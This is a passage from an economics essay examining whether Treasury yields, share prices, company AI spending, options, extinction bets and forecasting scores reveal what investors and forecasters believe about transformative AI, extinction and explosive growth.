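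The test therefore rules out the explanation that only the chance of extinction or abundance changed. It doesn't measure how much of the fall in real yields came from a change in that chance.

### How much would investors have had to change their minds?

To infer investors' beliefs from the falls in yields, Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model in which one representative investor sets prices. They look at real forward rates that start ten years ahead because they assume AI will have begun to affect long-run growth by then. Around the average release, these rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates in the sample.

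In the model, such a fall in yields could come from greater uncertainty about long-run growth, lower expected growth, or a lower yearly chance of extinction or abundance. Greater uncertainty would lower forward rates more at longer horizons. The actual fall was about the same at every horizon, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part. Either or both of the other causes could explain the fall.

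| If the whole fall came from | Change per release | Sum over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected growth (with σ at 2) | −0.049 points a year | −1.47 points a year |
| Lower yearly chance of extinction or abundance | −0.098 points | −2.93 points |

A fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of extinction or abundance is hard to believe, because the chance must have been at least 2.93% to begin with. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 45%. Investors in late 2022 would therefore have had to see at least a 45% chance or so of extinction or abundance arriving between 2032 and 2052, assuming neither had arrived before. Yet Halperin says that very few people in finance had even considered transformative AI at the time.

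Yields in 2022 are hard to reconcile with such a belief. At the end of 2022, the implied real rate for lending between year 10 and year 30 was about 1.6%. If the chance of extinction or abundance had added 2.93 percentage points to that rate, it would otherwise have been −1.3%, and investors would have accepted a loss of 1.3% a year for decades. If they already held the belief in November 2021, when the 30-year real yield averaged −0.44%, that yield would have been about −3.4% without it, which is even harder to explain.

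The growth version fits the yields of 2022 more easily, but it isn't very plausible either. It implies that investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 expected about 0.5% by the end of 2025, if nothing else changed their minds. According to Halperin, average forecasts by banks and consultancies hardly moved. The implied fall also depends on σ. If σ is 0.53, the average estimate from Chow and colleagues' data on 89 countries, expected growth would have had to fall by 5.5 percentage points.

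Adding up the estimates for each release is part of the problem, because the windows overlap. Each estimate is a simple average of the changes in its window, so a fall that belongs to three windows counts three times in the sum. Thirty windows of 60 daily changes contain 1,800 changes, but the sample has only about 820 trading days. The average day therefore counts a little more than twice, and a rough correction would reduce the 2.93 points to about 1.3. Investors in 2022 would then have had to assign about a 23% chance to extinction or abundance between year 10 and year 30. Without that chance, the rate would have been about 0.3%, which is low but not absurd.

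Investors also need not have held the whole belief at the start. Their fears or hopes could have grown at other times and shrunk around releases, since the estimates only compare releases with other dates. That would be odd, though, because yields fell most when forecasters thought AI was arriving sooner. Andrews and Farboodi call the falls in yields surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, so they turn to the explanations based on inequality, saving by the rich and government debt.

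### What changed between versions

The study has changed a lot since *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reported the first results. The table gives the implied fall in the yearly chance of extinction or abundance in three versions of the study.

| Version | Dates used | Forward rates | Fall per release | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15, in 2023–2024 | Ordinary Treasuries, years 4 to 10 | 0.132 points | 1.98 points |
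| September 2025 | 15, in 2023–2024 | Ordinary Treasuries, years 4 to 10 | 0.208 points | 3.12 points |
| July 2026 | 30, from 2022 to 2025 | TIPS, years 10 to 20 | 0.098 points | 2.93 points |

The first increase occurred because Andrews and Farboodi discovered that they had taken the July 2025 estimates from the wrong sample. The 2026 figures suit the theory better because they come from real yields and extend further into the future. But doubling the number of dates roughly halved the estimated effect of each one.

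The list of releases changed too. The 2025 versions included DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which the 2026 version leaves out of its main sample. The date for OpenAI's o1 moved from the full release in December 2024 to the preview in September, and the date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from March to May 2024. Each choice is defensible, but with so few dates, the result could depend on which list is used. Andrews and Farboodi test one alternative list, which adds 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fall around the "faster" dates, but the result is less significant.

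Some findings from 2025 raise doubts about whether the releases carried much news. Andrews and Farboodi expected yields to move more than usual around releases, but in no consistent direction, because some models would impress investors and others would disappoint them. Instead, they found that the movements were of ordinary size and tended to be downward. Dates without any special news could produce that pattern if they happened to fall in weeks when yields were declining.

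Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious in interpreting the yield movements. In July 2025, they wrote that recent releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. By September, they were stressing that something other than AI might have moved yields. In the 2026 version, they conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but leave open whether investors expect more growth or less.

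Kung and Paron, together with Hanno Lustig, studied the same 17 dates as the 2025 list, though two came too late in 2024 for the full 15-day window. They report that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window and by 9.0 over fifteen days. Breakeven inflation and the term premium also fell. Because the dates are the same, this is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that most of the fall came close to the release, when unrelated news had less time to affect yields.

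Their fiscal explanation also requires much smaller changes in belief. They estimate that yields would fall 70 basis points for an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth, so a fall of nine basis points would require investors to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release, or 0.2 points over all 17. Investors could easily have done that without expecting anything like transformative AI.

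### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in these studies are closed, so people can use them only through the company that made them. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones, all released between late 2022 and August 2025. The open-weight models came from companies including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI.

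Yields moved in opposite directions. The table shows the change in 30-year yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it.

| | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

Across all 47 models, the effect is close to zero because falls in yields around closed-model releases and rises around open-model releases cancel out. The size of these movements is therefore much less puzzling, since investors need not have changed their beliefs much in total.

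The fall in yields around closed model releases and the difference between the two groups are more robust than the rise around open-weight releases. In some of Björkegren's checks, such as those with five-day windows or controls for other news, that rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. TIPS yields also moved much less than ordinary Treasury yields, while expected inflation rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, so much of the difference between the two groups reflects expected inflation rather than real rates.

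The contrast between open and closed models makes it harder to attribute the falls in yields to AI progress itself, because both kinds use similar technology. If investors were learning about AI's capabilities from each release, the most capable models should have moved yields most. Björkegren also compared high-scoring models with low-scoring ones, and models close to the best available with those further behind, but neither comparison explained the movements in yields.

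Investors might instead care about who will benefit. Many firms can build on an open model, so its release could lead more of them to borrow and invest, and could spread the gains more widely. A closed model might concentrate the gains among the owners of a few companies, which would fit Maresca's account of bond buyers who lose out. Investors might also think open models are more dangerous, as some people who worry about AI risk do, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. That would explain why yields rose after open releases but not why they fell after closed ones. Björkegren doesn't choose among such explanations and allows that the release dates may coincide with market movements for some other reason.

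His results also conflict with the division into "faster" and "slower" releases. Using the same Metaculus question, he found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later. The conflict may arise because he combined open and closed models. Among closed models alone, his estimates suggest a larger fall when the forecast moved earlier, but they are extremely imprecise. The two studies agree that yields fell around closed releases, which is unsurprising because they use many of the same dates.

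### Early falls, bank failures and crowded dates

In the 2026 results, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this to leaks and early access. Some information does get out early, but the examples are of a few days, not two or three weeks. METR had early access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, and according to Björkegren, a betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move four days before the release. Rumours may circulate for longer. Still, when half of the window comes before the release, it is harder to tell which news moved yields.

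The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 is the most obvious alternative explanation for a fall in yields around a single date. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1 four days later, when frightened investors were buying safe bonds, which lowers yields. With 30-day windows, the collapse also affects the estimate for Google's Bard, released on 6 February. Andrews and Farboodi therefore recalculated the results, leaving out every possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the "faster" releases in every case, so the bank's collapse can't explain the whole pattern. But leaving out some sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant, so the evidence depends on a handful of dates.

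They also checked whether companies tend to release models around other events that move bond yields. They drew their random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, large technology conferences, Treasury auctions, or reports on inflation, jobs or retail sales. The falls in long-bond yields around "faster" releases remained unusual in every comparison, and remained significant after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. A simple coincidence with the economic calendar is therefore unlikely.

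Crowding is harder to deal with because every trading day in 2025 falls within 30 trading days of at least one release on the list, leaving no ordinary period that year for comparison. Separating the effects of neighbouring releases requires assuming that all releases in a group affect yields in the same way. Google and OpenAI, for example, released models on 30 and 31 January 2025. The windows covering 15 trading days either side of each release share 30 of their 31 days, so no statistical method can reliably show which model moved yields. The releases therefore provide well under 30 separate pieces of evidence.

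The falls in yields around "faster" closed releases are worth taking seriously, but they aren't enough to infer what investors believe about extinction or explosive growth. They are small enough that a change in the term premium or in expected monetary policy could have produced them. Even if AI news caused them, investors might have expected only a modest improvement in the government's finances, an unequal boom or a safer world.

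Releases after December 2025 allow a cleaner test because they did not influence the choice of method. Researchers would need to fix the list of companies, the 15-day window and the Metaculus question before looking at yields. They should also include open-weight models, since the two main studies disagree about whether the forecasts matter once the sample includes them. Releases that clearly disappointed would be the most informative. If yields rose when forecasters moved their predicted date for advanced AI later, and fell when they moved it earlier, it would be much harder to attribute the original result to chance movements in a few weeks.

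## Do share prices tell more than bonds?

Shares in companies that build AI or sell the chips for it seem to be a more direct measure of beliefs about AI than Treasury yields, because shareholders profit if the technology succeeds. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, according to Wachter and Wachter. That is expensive, but a share price depends on both expected profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them. AI could raise both, with opposite effects on the price.

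### Why faster growth can lower share prices

If a company's dividend grows at the rate *g* forever and investors require a return of *r*, its shares are worth

price = dividend / (*r* − *g*).

Faster growth raises the price if *r* is fixed, but by the Ramsey rule, *r* rises with growth too. Suppose ρ is 1%, investors want an extra 3% for the risk of owning shares, and dividends grow as fast as the economy. Then *r* is 4% + σ*g*, and the price is the dividend divided by 4% + (σ − 1)*g*. The table gives the price as a multiple of the yearly dividend.

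| Growth | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| 5% | 67 | 25 | 11 |
| 7% | 200 | 25 | 9 |
| 30% | no finite price | 25 | 3 |

If investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 5%, share prices double when σ is 0.5, stay the same when it is 1 and fall by a third when it is 2. (In the case with no finite price, dividends grow faster than investors discount them. No real boom could last forever, so a real price would be finite but very high.)

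Economists disagree about which column is realistic. In an appendix to their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite John Cochrane, who argues that faster growth lowers share prices in practice. In their academic paper, Chow and colleagues add that macroeconomists often choose a σ above 1, while specialists in asset prices typically choose one below 1. Their own average estimate from 89 countries was 0.53, so by their own evidence, news of faster growth should raise share prices. (In both places they state the condition the wrong way round. Faster growth lowers prices when σ is above 1, which means that the elasticity they use, its inverse, is below 1.)

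Fear of extinction makes share prices even harder to interpret. An extinction hazard of 1% a year adds one percentage point to *r*. Suppose σ is 0.5 and investors come to expect 4% growth instead of 2%, together with a 1% hazard. Shares still cost 33 times the dividend, because the two changes cancel out. The main advantage of bonds over shares as a guide to transformative AI is that both changes raise the safe real rate, in this case from 2% to 4%.

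### The case against forecasting AI from shares

Chow and colleagues call it "simply futile" to infer AI timelines from share prices. Their main reason is that AI companies can earn large profits only if humanity survives, so a share price averages over futures where the shares are very valuable and futures where they are worthless.

Even if AI goes well, shareholders might not get the profits. When the appendix appeared, OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and other companies might promise to give away a windfall. A government might also nationalise a company that built such a powerful technology. Or the company that builds it might be privately held, as OpenAI was then, so its shares would not trade on a stock exchange.

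Commenters on the appendix tried to avoid the last problem by looking at Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI for a rumoured maximum return of $105 billion. One commenter estimated that this could raise Microsoft's value by $1 trillion, or 60%. Another pointed out that the estimate treated the $105 billion as yearly revenue, when it was a total spread over many years. The full $105 billion was only about 6% of Microsoft's value at the time. When Microsoft confirmed the deal, its shares rose by about 1%, which was within their normal daily variation.

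A better reply came from a commenter who had previously suggested watching chipmakers. Interest rates affect the value of all companies' future profits, so comparing chipmakers' shares with the rest of the market removes much of the effect of rate changes. Most chipmakers are publicly traded and would be hard for new competitors to replace. The commenter added that Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in less than a year, almost exactly what Chow and colleagues thought a bet on interest rates might earn.

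This comparison helps show whether investors expect unusual profits from AI. But a LessWrong reader of the appendix by Chow and colleagues noted that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth without an AI boom. The missing baseline is as much of a problem for share prices as it is for bonds. Investors could also expect unusual profits without expecting 30% economic growth.

Comparing Nvidia's share price with a supermarket chain's gives no information about the risk of extinction. Both companies would be worthless if humanity died out, so the risk cancels out of the ratio of their share prices, as it does for two bonds.

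The extinction risk cancels out exactly only if both companies pay their dividends at the same times. Suppose an AI company's shares cost 50 times its dividend because its profits lie far in the future, while an ordinary company's cost 20 times. A new extinction hazard of 1% a year would lower these multiples to 33 and 17, and their ratio from 2.5 to 2. Fear of extinction therefore makes AI shares relatively cheaper, if anything, though higher expected profits could easily hide the effect.

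### What company spending implies

Wachter and Wachter avoid some of these problems by starting from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most investment in AI infrastructure. The table gives their combined capital spending.

| Year | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

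The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4% of American GDP. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself, and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending. They assume that AI equipment wears out at 25% a year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, which implies an initial stock of $620 billion. In their model, the optimal stock is proportional to productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, companies need about $1,670 billion of equipment. Building the extra equipment costs about $1,050 billion, and replacing worn-out equipment from 2024 to 2027 costs another $1,400 billion. The total is about $2,450 billion, which matches the spending in the table for those years.

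Three-quarters of that spending is a forecast or an estimate, and none of the five companies has published guidance for 2027. But the result doesn't depend too heavily on that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the factor would be about 2.4.

A productivity gain of 2.7 in a small sector adds only about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter get their larger numbers by adding a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

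| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The 50% figure was chosen because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The spending data don't imply it, so the high end of the range comes largely from an assumption. Even the "singularity" adds less than 7% a year to GDP from 2024 to 2030, far below explosive growth.

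The method measures what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that didn't come. The five companies might also be overspending because each hopes to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter test this by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain still ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a review of new research on AI, accepts the spending as a good measure of AI firms' beliefs but points to the assumptions about market power and boom probabilities.

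These beliefs may not be widespread. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, measured companies' optimism about AI from their earnings calls. Among listed American companies, all the growth in capital and research spending came from the largest ones that were optimistic about AI.

Spending on data centres also provides little evidence about the distant future or extinction. A server lasts about four years, so its owner needs only a few good years to make a profit. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies require a 15% return and lose 25% of their equipment each year, so a unit of capital has to earn 40% a year. An extinction hazard of 1% a year would raise that to 41% and reduce the amount of equipment companies want by less than 4%, which nobody could detect during a boom that nearly triples that amount.

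### Do high valuations imply fast growth?

Wachter and Wachter use share prices for the years after 2030. A price of 94 times dividends means a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add a 5% risk premium to the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS, which gives a required return of roughly 8%. The constant-growth formula then implies that dividends grow by about 7% a year. They assume the AI sector grows at this rate and calculate that this requires a 4% chance of another boom each year.

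This estimate is much weaker than the one from spending. Nobody observes the 5% premium, and if investors required only 3%, the implied growth would be below 5%. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks were worth another 1.5% a year, the implied growth in total payments would be 1.5 points lower. The S&P 500 also contains many companies outside AI, so its expected growth may differ from the AI sector's.

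The 7% is also hard to reconcile with bond yields. If everyone were sure of 7% growth, σ were 1 and ρ were 1%, the safe real rate would be 8%, not 2.7%. Wachter and Wachter treat the required return as fixed because they assume that global investors will supply any amount of capital at that return. That is reasonable for a boom in one small country but not for a boom that might transform the world economy. In a separate calculation they drop this assumption and set σ at 1. Total wealth then stays at 49.5 times consumption however much growth investors expect, so a high valuation in that model isn't evidence that they expect fast growth.

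The separate calculation, which treats investors' dislike of risk as distinct from their wish to smooth consumption, suggests why a boom might barely affect bonds. Suppose AI has come to dominate the economy and there is a 4% chance each year of a boom that nearly doubles consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, the safe rate rises by about two percentage points. With a risk aversion of 3, it rises by only half a point, while the equity premium rises by about three points. The safe rate rises less because investors who dislike risk more give more weight to the futures without a boom, when they will need the money.

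The moderate scenario adds about 30% to GDP by 2050 on average. But 44% of the simulations have no further boom and add only about 5%, while at least 10% of them add 58% or more. Wachter and Wachter therefore provide evidence that some large companies are optimistic about AI, but not a precise forecast.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

A high price for AI shares could also mean that their owners fear AI. Chen models a household that might lose much of its income to AI. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Its best protection is to buy listed AI shares, but they protect it only partly because much of the gain goes to private companies, founders and firms that don't exist yet.

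In the singularity, dividends on AI shares rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those on other shares rise by 20%. With σ at 4, an extra dollar is also worth about 3.2 times as much to the household, which has become poorer. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs money, so it will pay a high price for them before the singularity.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that cause extinction | AI shares, price / dividend | Other shares, price / dividend | Ratio |
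|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction narrows the gap because the insurance pays only if the household survives. But a ratio of 1.7 could mean that investors fear either a 0.8% chance of a singularity that everyone survives or a 1% chance of one that has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

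The safe real rate would fall in this model too, by about 2.1 percentage points if the chance of a singularity is 1% and nobody expects extinction. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chen's mechanism could raise bond and share prices together. Expensive AI shares and low bond yields would then both reflect investors' fear.

It is hard to know how much of the actual price of AI shares this explains. Chen compares the model with the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy share index that has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But faster earnings growth could explain part of that difference, and both indexes contain AI companies. The model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If a singularity multiplied total consumption by ten but halved the household's own, the household would value the insurance so highly that AI shares would have no finite price.

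AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The share prices above don't depend on that proposition, and the published formula reproduces the figures for other shares.

Long-run returns could help show whether investors buy AI shares out of fear or optimism. People accept low average returns on insurance, so if Chen is right, once investors have bid up the prices of AI shares, those shares should earn less than others in the years before a singularity. But share returns vary so much that it could take decades to tell.

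### What happened around model releases

If a new model changed investors' expectations of AI profits, AI shares should have moved around its release. Andrews and Farboodi applied the method they used for bonds to the S&P 500 and Nvidia. Except for short periods early in the windows, both moved as they did around random dates, whether forecasters had moved their expected date for advanced AI earlier or later.

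For Nvidia, this is weak evidence that the releases had no effect. Suppose a share typically moves by 3% a day. It would then move by about 23% over 60 trading days, and the average over 30 releases with separate windows would vary by about 4% by chance. An effect would have to be about 8% to stand out, and larger than that here because the windows overlap.

The S&P 500 is less volatile, so its ordinary behaviour is a little more informative. If the required return fell by 0.1 percentage points, as real yields roughly did, and nothing else changed, shares that cost 25 times their dividends would rise by 2.6%, and shares that cost 94 times their dividends would rise by 10%. A 10% rise would have been hard to miss. Investors might have offset such a rise by lowering their growth forecasts or demanding a larger risk premium, and the constant-growth formula may also exaggerate how strongly real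 shares respond to interest rates.

Corporate bonds gave a clearer signal. Their extra yield rose around the "slower" releases, which might mean that investors thought disappointing progress would make it harder for companies to repay debts that depended on AI. Credit default swaps were less informative, because the price of five-year insurance against an American default moved unusually only in an early stretch around the "faster" releases. Even a clear movement would have concerned only the next five years, and such insurance is useless against extinction.

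### Land, commodities and options

Land and raw materials could become extremely valuable if AI can replace workers but nothing can replace land or copper. Chow and colleagues point out that this depends on how easily producers can use less of them, which is very uncertain. A higher interest rate would also reduce the present value of future rents, and extinction would end those rents, so land prices are ambiguous for the same reasons share prices are. Commodity prices also respond to current demand, so copper could become expensive because companies are building data centres this year, whatever they expect for 2045.

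Options could reveal more about extreme outcomes. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a future date. An investor who buys an option to purchase at $400 and sells one at $401 receives $1 if the share ends above $401 and nothing if it ends below $400. An observer can compare options with many fixed purchase prices to work out what investors will pay for a dollar in each range of outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 1996 study by Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein as an example of this method.

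To convert those prices into probabilities, we still need to know how useful the money would be to investors. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI company's shares quadruple costs two cents. If a dollar would be worth as much to investors then as it is now, they see a 2% chance. If they would be so rich that a dollar was worth only what 25 cents is worth to them now, they see an 8% chance. If AI would make them poorer, so that a dollar was worth twice as much as now, as it might be for Chen's household, they see a 1% chance.

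Some buyers may also want such contracts for unusual reasons. A commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues recommended options on AI and chip companies to donors who would have the most use for money if AI arrived soon. Enough such purchases would raise the price even if nobody's forecast had changed. Options on shares also rarely last more than a few years, so they can't replace 30-year bonds as a source of long-term forecasts.

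## How far can market prices serve as an estimate of AI risk?

Before a regulator can draw conclusions about AI risk from market prices, she needs to know how those prices would move if investors were frightened, which depends on what they fear. Even if bond yields are ordinary, shares are expensive and insurance is easy to buy, those facts alone don't show that AI isn't very dangerous.

### Five futures and one yield

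The table shows what should happen to prices if investors come to expect each of five outcomes.

| Expected outcome | Long-term real yield | Share prices | Price of insurance against AI harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Rises | Fall | Hardly changes, because nobody could claim |
| AI takes permanent control and property claims lapse | Rises | Fall | Hardly changes, because nobody would pay claims |
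| A severe disaster that people survive, with governments still paying their debts | Falls | Probably fall | Rises, unless insurers exclude the disaster |
| Fast growth that savers share in | Rises | Rise or fall | Rises or falls |
| Stagnation | Falls | Rise or fall | Hardly changes |

People who expected to survive under AI control without property rights might stockpile food or tools, but they would have no use for bonds that nobody would honour.

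Three of the five outcomes raise the yield and two lower it, so an unchanged yield could mean that investors expect nothing unusual or that they expect several unusual outcomes whose effects cancel out. A small chance of a disaster that people survive can offset the effect of a larger chance of extinction, and so can a chance of stagnation. The next table compares two groups of investors, with σ at 1 and ρ at 1%.

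| | Calm investors | Worried investors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction within 30 years | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of no growth for 30 years | 0% | 24% |
| Chance of 2% growth a year | 100% | 56% |
| 30-year real yield | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The worried investors see only a 56% chance of an ordinary future, but they would pay the same price for the bond as the calm ones. Comparing yields across maturities would hardly help the regulator either. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the worried investors would demand a ten-year yield of 3.1%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the calm ones.

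The philosopher William MacAskill has put the chance of stagnation at 35%, while the forecasting group Samotsvety put it at 5%. When a reader raised the issue in the discussion of the 2023 forum post, one of the post's authors agreed that real rates were consistent with investors expecting some chance of transformative AI and some chance of a new dark age, though he thought the dark age unlikely.

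The regulator could ask her adviser which of the five outcomes the calm prices are supposed to rule out, and how far each price would have had to move. The adviser has a good answer for 30% growth that is certain and close. But for a 20% chance of extinction over 30 years, the yield would be expected to move only about 0.7 percentage points, less than the uncertainty about what it would have been without AI.

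### A contract that pays on extinction

If existing prices mix several outcomes together, selling a contract on extinction alone would not solve the problem. A contract that paid $1 in 2050 if humanity had died out by then would have a price of zero however likely extinction was, because nobody could spend the dollar. Anyone who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

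The other side of the trade, a contract that pays $1 in 2050 if humanity survives, is effectively a bond. On a typical prediction market, the buyers of the two contracts put up $1 between them and the winner takes it. If the exchange pays no interest and money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the survival contract is worth at most 39 cents in 2026. The buyer of the extinction contract would have to put up the other 61 cents for something that can never benefit them. If people traded anyway, for fun or to make a point, the price would depend on their motives and the lost interest as well as the risk.

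### Bets paid in advance

A pessimist can benefit from a bet on extinction if she gets the money first. In one such bet, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 in January 2017 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control has ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

Doubling the money in 13 years is a real return of

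(200/100)^(1/13) − 1 = 5.5% a year,

or 5.3% with continuous compounding. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting.

The part of this return that could be compensation for extinction is what remains after subtracting what Caplan would want for an ordinary loan. Thirty-year TIPS yielded about 0.9% on average between 2015 and 2019, which would leave 4.4 percentage points a year, equivalent to a 44% chance of extinction by 2030. But that is the US government's borrowing rate, and a comparable personal loan to Yudkowsky could have cost more. If it would have cost 3% after inflation, the remainder is 2.3 points and the implied chance is 26%. If it would have cost as much as the bet did, nothing is left for extinction. Financially, the bet is nearly the same as any other loan, and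 one reader of Caplan's announcement asked how it differed.

The 44% is the probability at which the bet would break even for someone who could otherwise earn or borrow at 0.9%, not anyone's forecast. Caplan accepted because he thought the danger was far smaller than that. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his own. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

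The bet also defines the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken control of everything else. A regulator worried about a permanent loss of control could not use this price to estimate that risk.

Repayment is a problem for larger bets of this kind. Someone who is sure that the world will end has little reason to save money to repay the lender, so the strongest believers are also the riskiest borrowers, and lenders will want a higher return from them. The lender could ask for $200 in a locked account as security, but then the pessimist gives up $200 to receive $100 and has less to spend in her last years. A house would be better security because she could keep living in it. Greg Colbourn, who has offered several such bets, said he had been told that a contract of this kind would probably not be enforceable.

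Colbourn took Yudkowsky's side in a new bet with Caplan, who says the terms are the same (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 1 January 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. This return is higher than in the first bet because the two men kept the old payout and deadline when less time was left, so the increase need not reflect a change in anyone's forecast. Yet subtracting a 2% real yield from both bets would make the extinction hazard seem to have risen from about 3 percentage points a year to at least 15.

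Colbourn's motives would make the price hard to interpret in any case. In 2024 he agreed to a bet in which €10,000 went to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and he owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He said his main reason was to show how seriously he took the danger. He also had no stable income, so banks would not lend to him, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. If the world survives, he will pay about 21% a year after inflation, partly for the publicity.

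Betting on growth is much easier. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of one such bet. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, in some quarter before the end of 2033, American GDP per person will have risen at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that this won't happen. The odds imply a probability of 20%, which needs little correction. If MacAskill's side won and their own spending had also risen by 15%, a dollar would be worth about 13% less to them (with σ at 1), so they would need a 22% chance of winning, rather than 20%, to break even.

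The 20% still isn't a market forecast, because five people negotiated the bet and no escrow guarantees payment. MacAskill's winnings would also go to charities working on AI safety and similar risks, not to him. The bet works because everyone involved expects to be alive when the statistics come out. If AI killed everyone in 2031, neither side would collect, so the 20% doesn't measure the chance of that.

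### Why forecasting questions can reward low answers

Forecasting websites avoid the problem of interest rates by awarding points instead of money, but points are also useless after extinction. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives global catastrophe as one example of this problem. Another is an employee who is asked how likely her firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and is paid only afterwards. She can collect only if the firm survives, so her best answer is zero, whatever she believes.

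The effect is easy to calculate for the Brier score, a common penalty for wrong forecasts. If a forecaster reports the probability *G*, her penalty is (1 − *G*)² if the event happens and *G*² if it doesn't. Suppose she believes the true probability is *p*, and a penalty after extinction matters to her only *w* times as much as a penalty in a world that survives. She then wants to minimise

*wp*(1 − *G*)² + (1 − *p*)*G*²,

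and the best report is

*G* = *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*).

If *w* is 1, her best answer is her true estimate, *p*. If she believes the risk is 20% but *w* is 0.1, her best answer is 2.4%. If *w* is 0, meaning she doesn't care at all about her score after extinction, her best answer is zero.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters respond to incentives like this. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied 202 Metaculus users and compared questions that resolve on a fixed date with questions about events that could happen early. When the forecasters gave a 25% probability, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on the others. Hoga and Lehmann attribute this to forecasters getting their points sooner if they predict an event and it happens early. The difference persisted after they controlled for question topic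 and differences between forecasters, but some of it might still come from a general tendency to expect too much change.

That bias could make Metaculus forecasts of human-level AI too early, while the site's forecasts of extinction could be too low. A regulator who combined the two to estimate how often advanced AI would lead to extinction could understate the danger, because both errors would lower the estimate.

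In October 2025, the community forecast was 1% on a Metaculus question about whether humans will go extinct by 2100 (jzima, 2017). The median was also 1% on an AI-specific Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which had only 44 forecasters by January 2025. That median hides how much the forecasters disagreed. Their mean answer was 19.1%, so if each answer counted equally, the higher half of the answers must have averaged at least 37%.

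These numbers don't prove that forecasters deliberately gave low answers, since many people sincerely think extinction is very unlikely and others answer carefully without thinking about points. But regular Metaculus users have reported hearing jokes about answering low because nobody would be left to keep score, and one suspected that several people were not joking.

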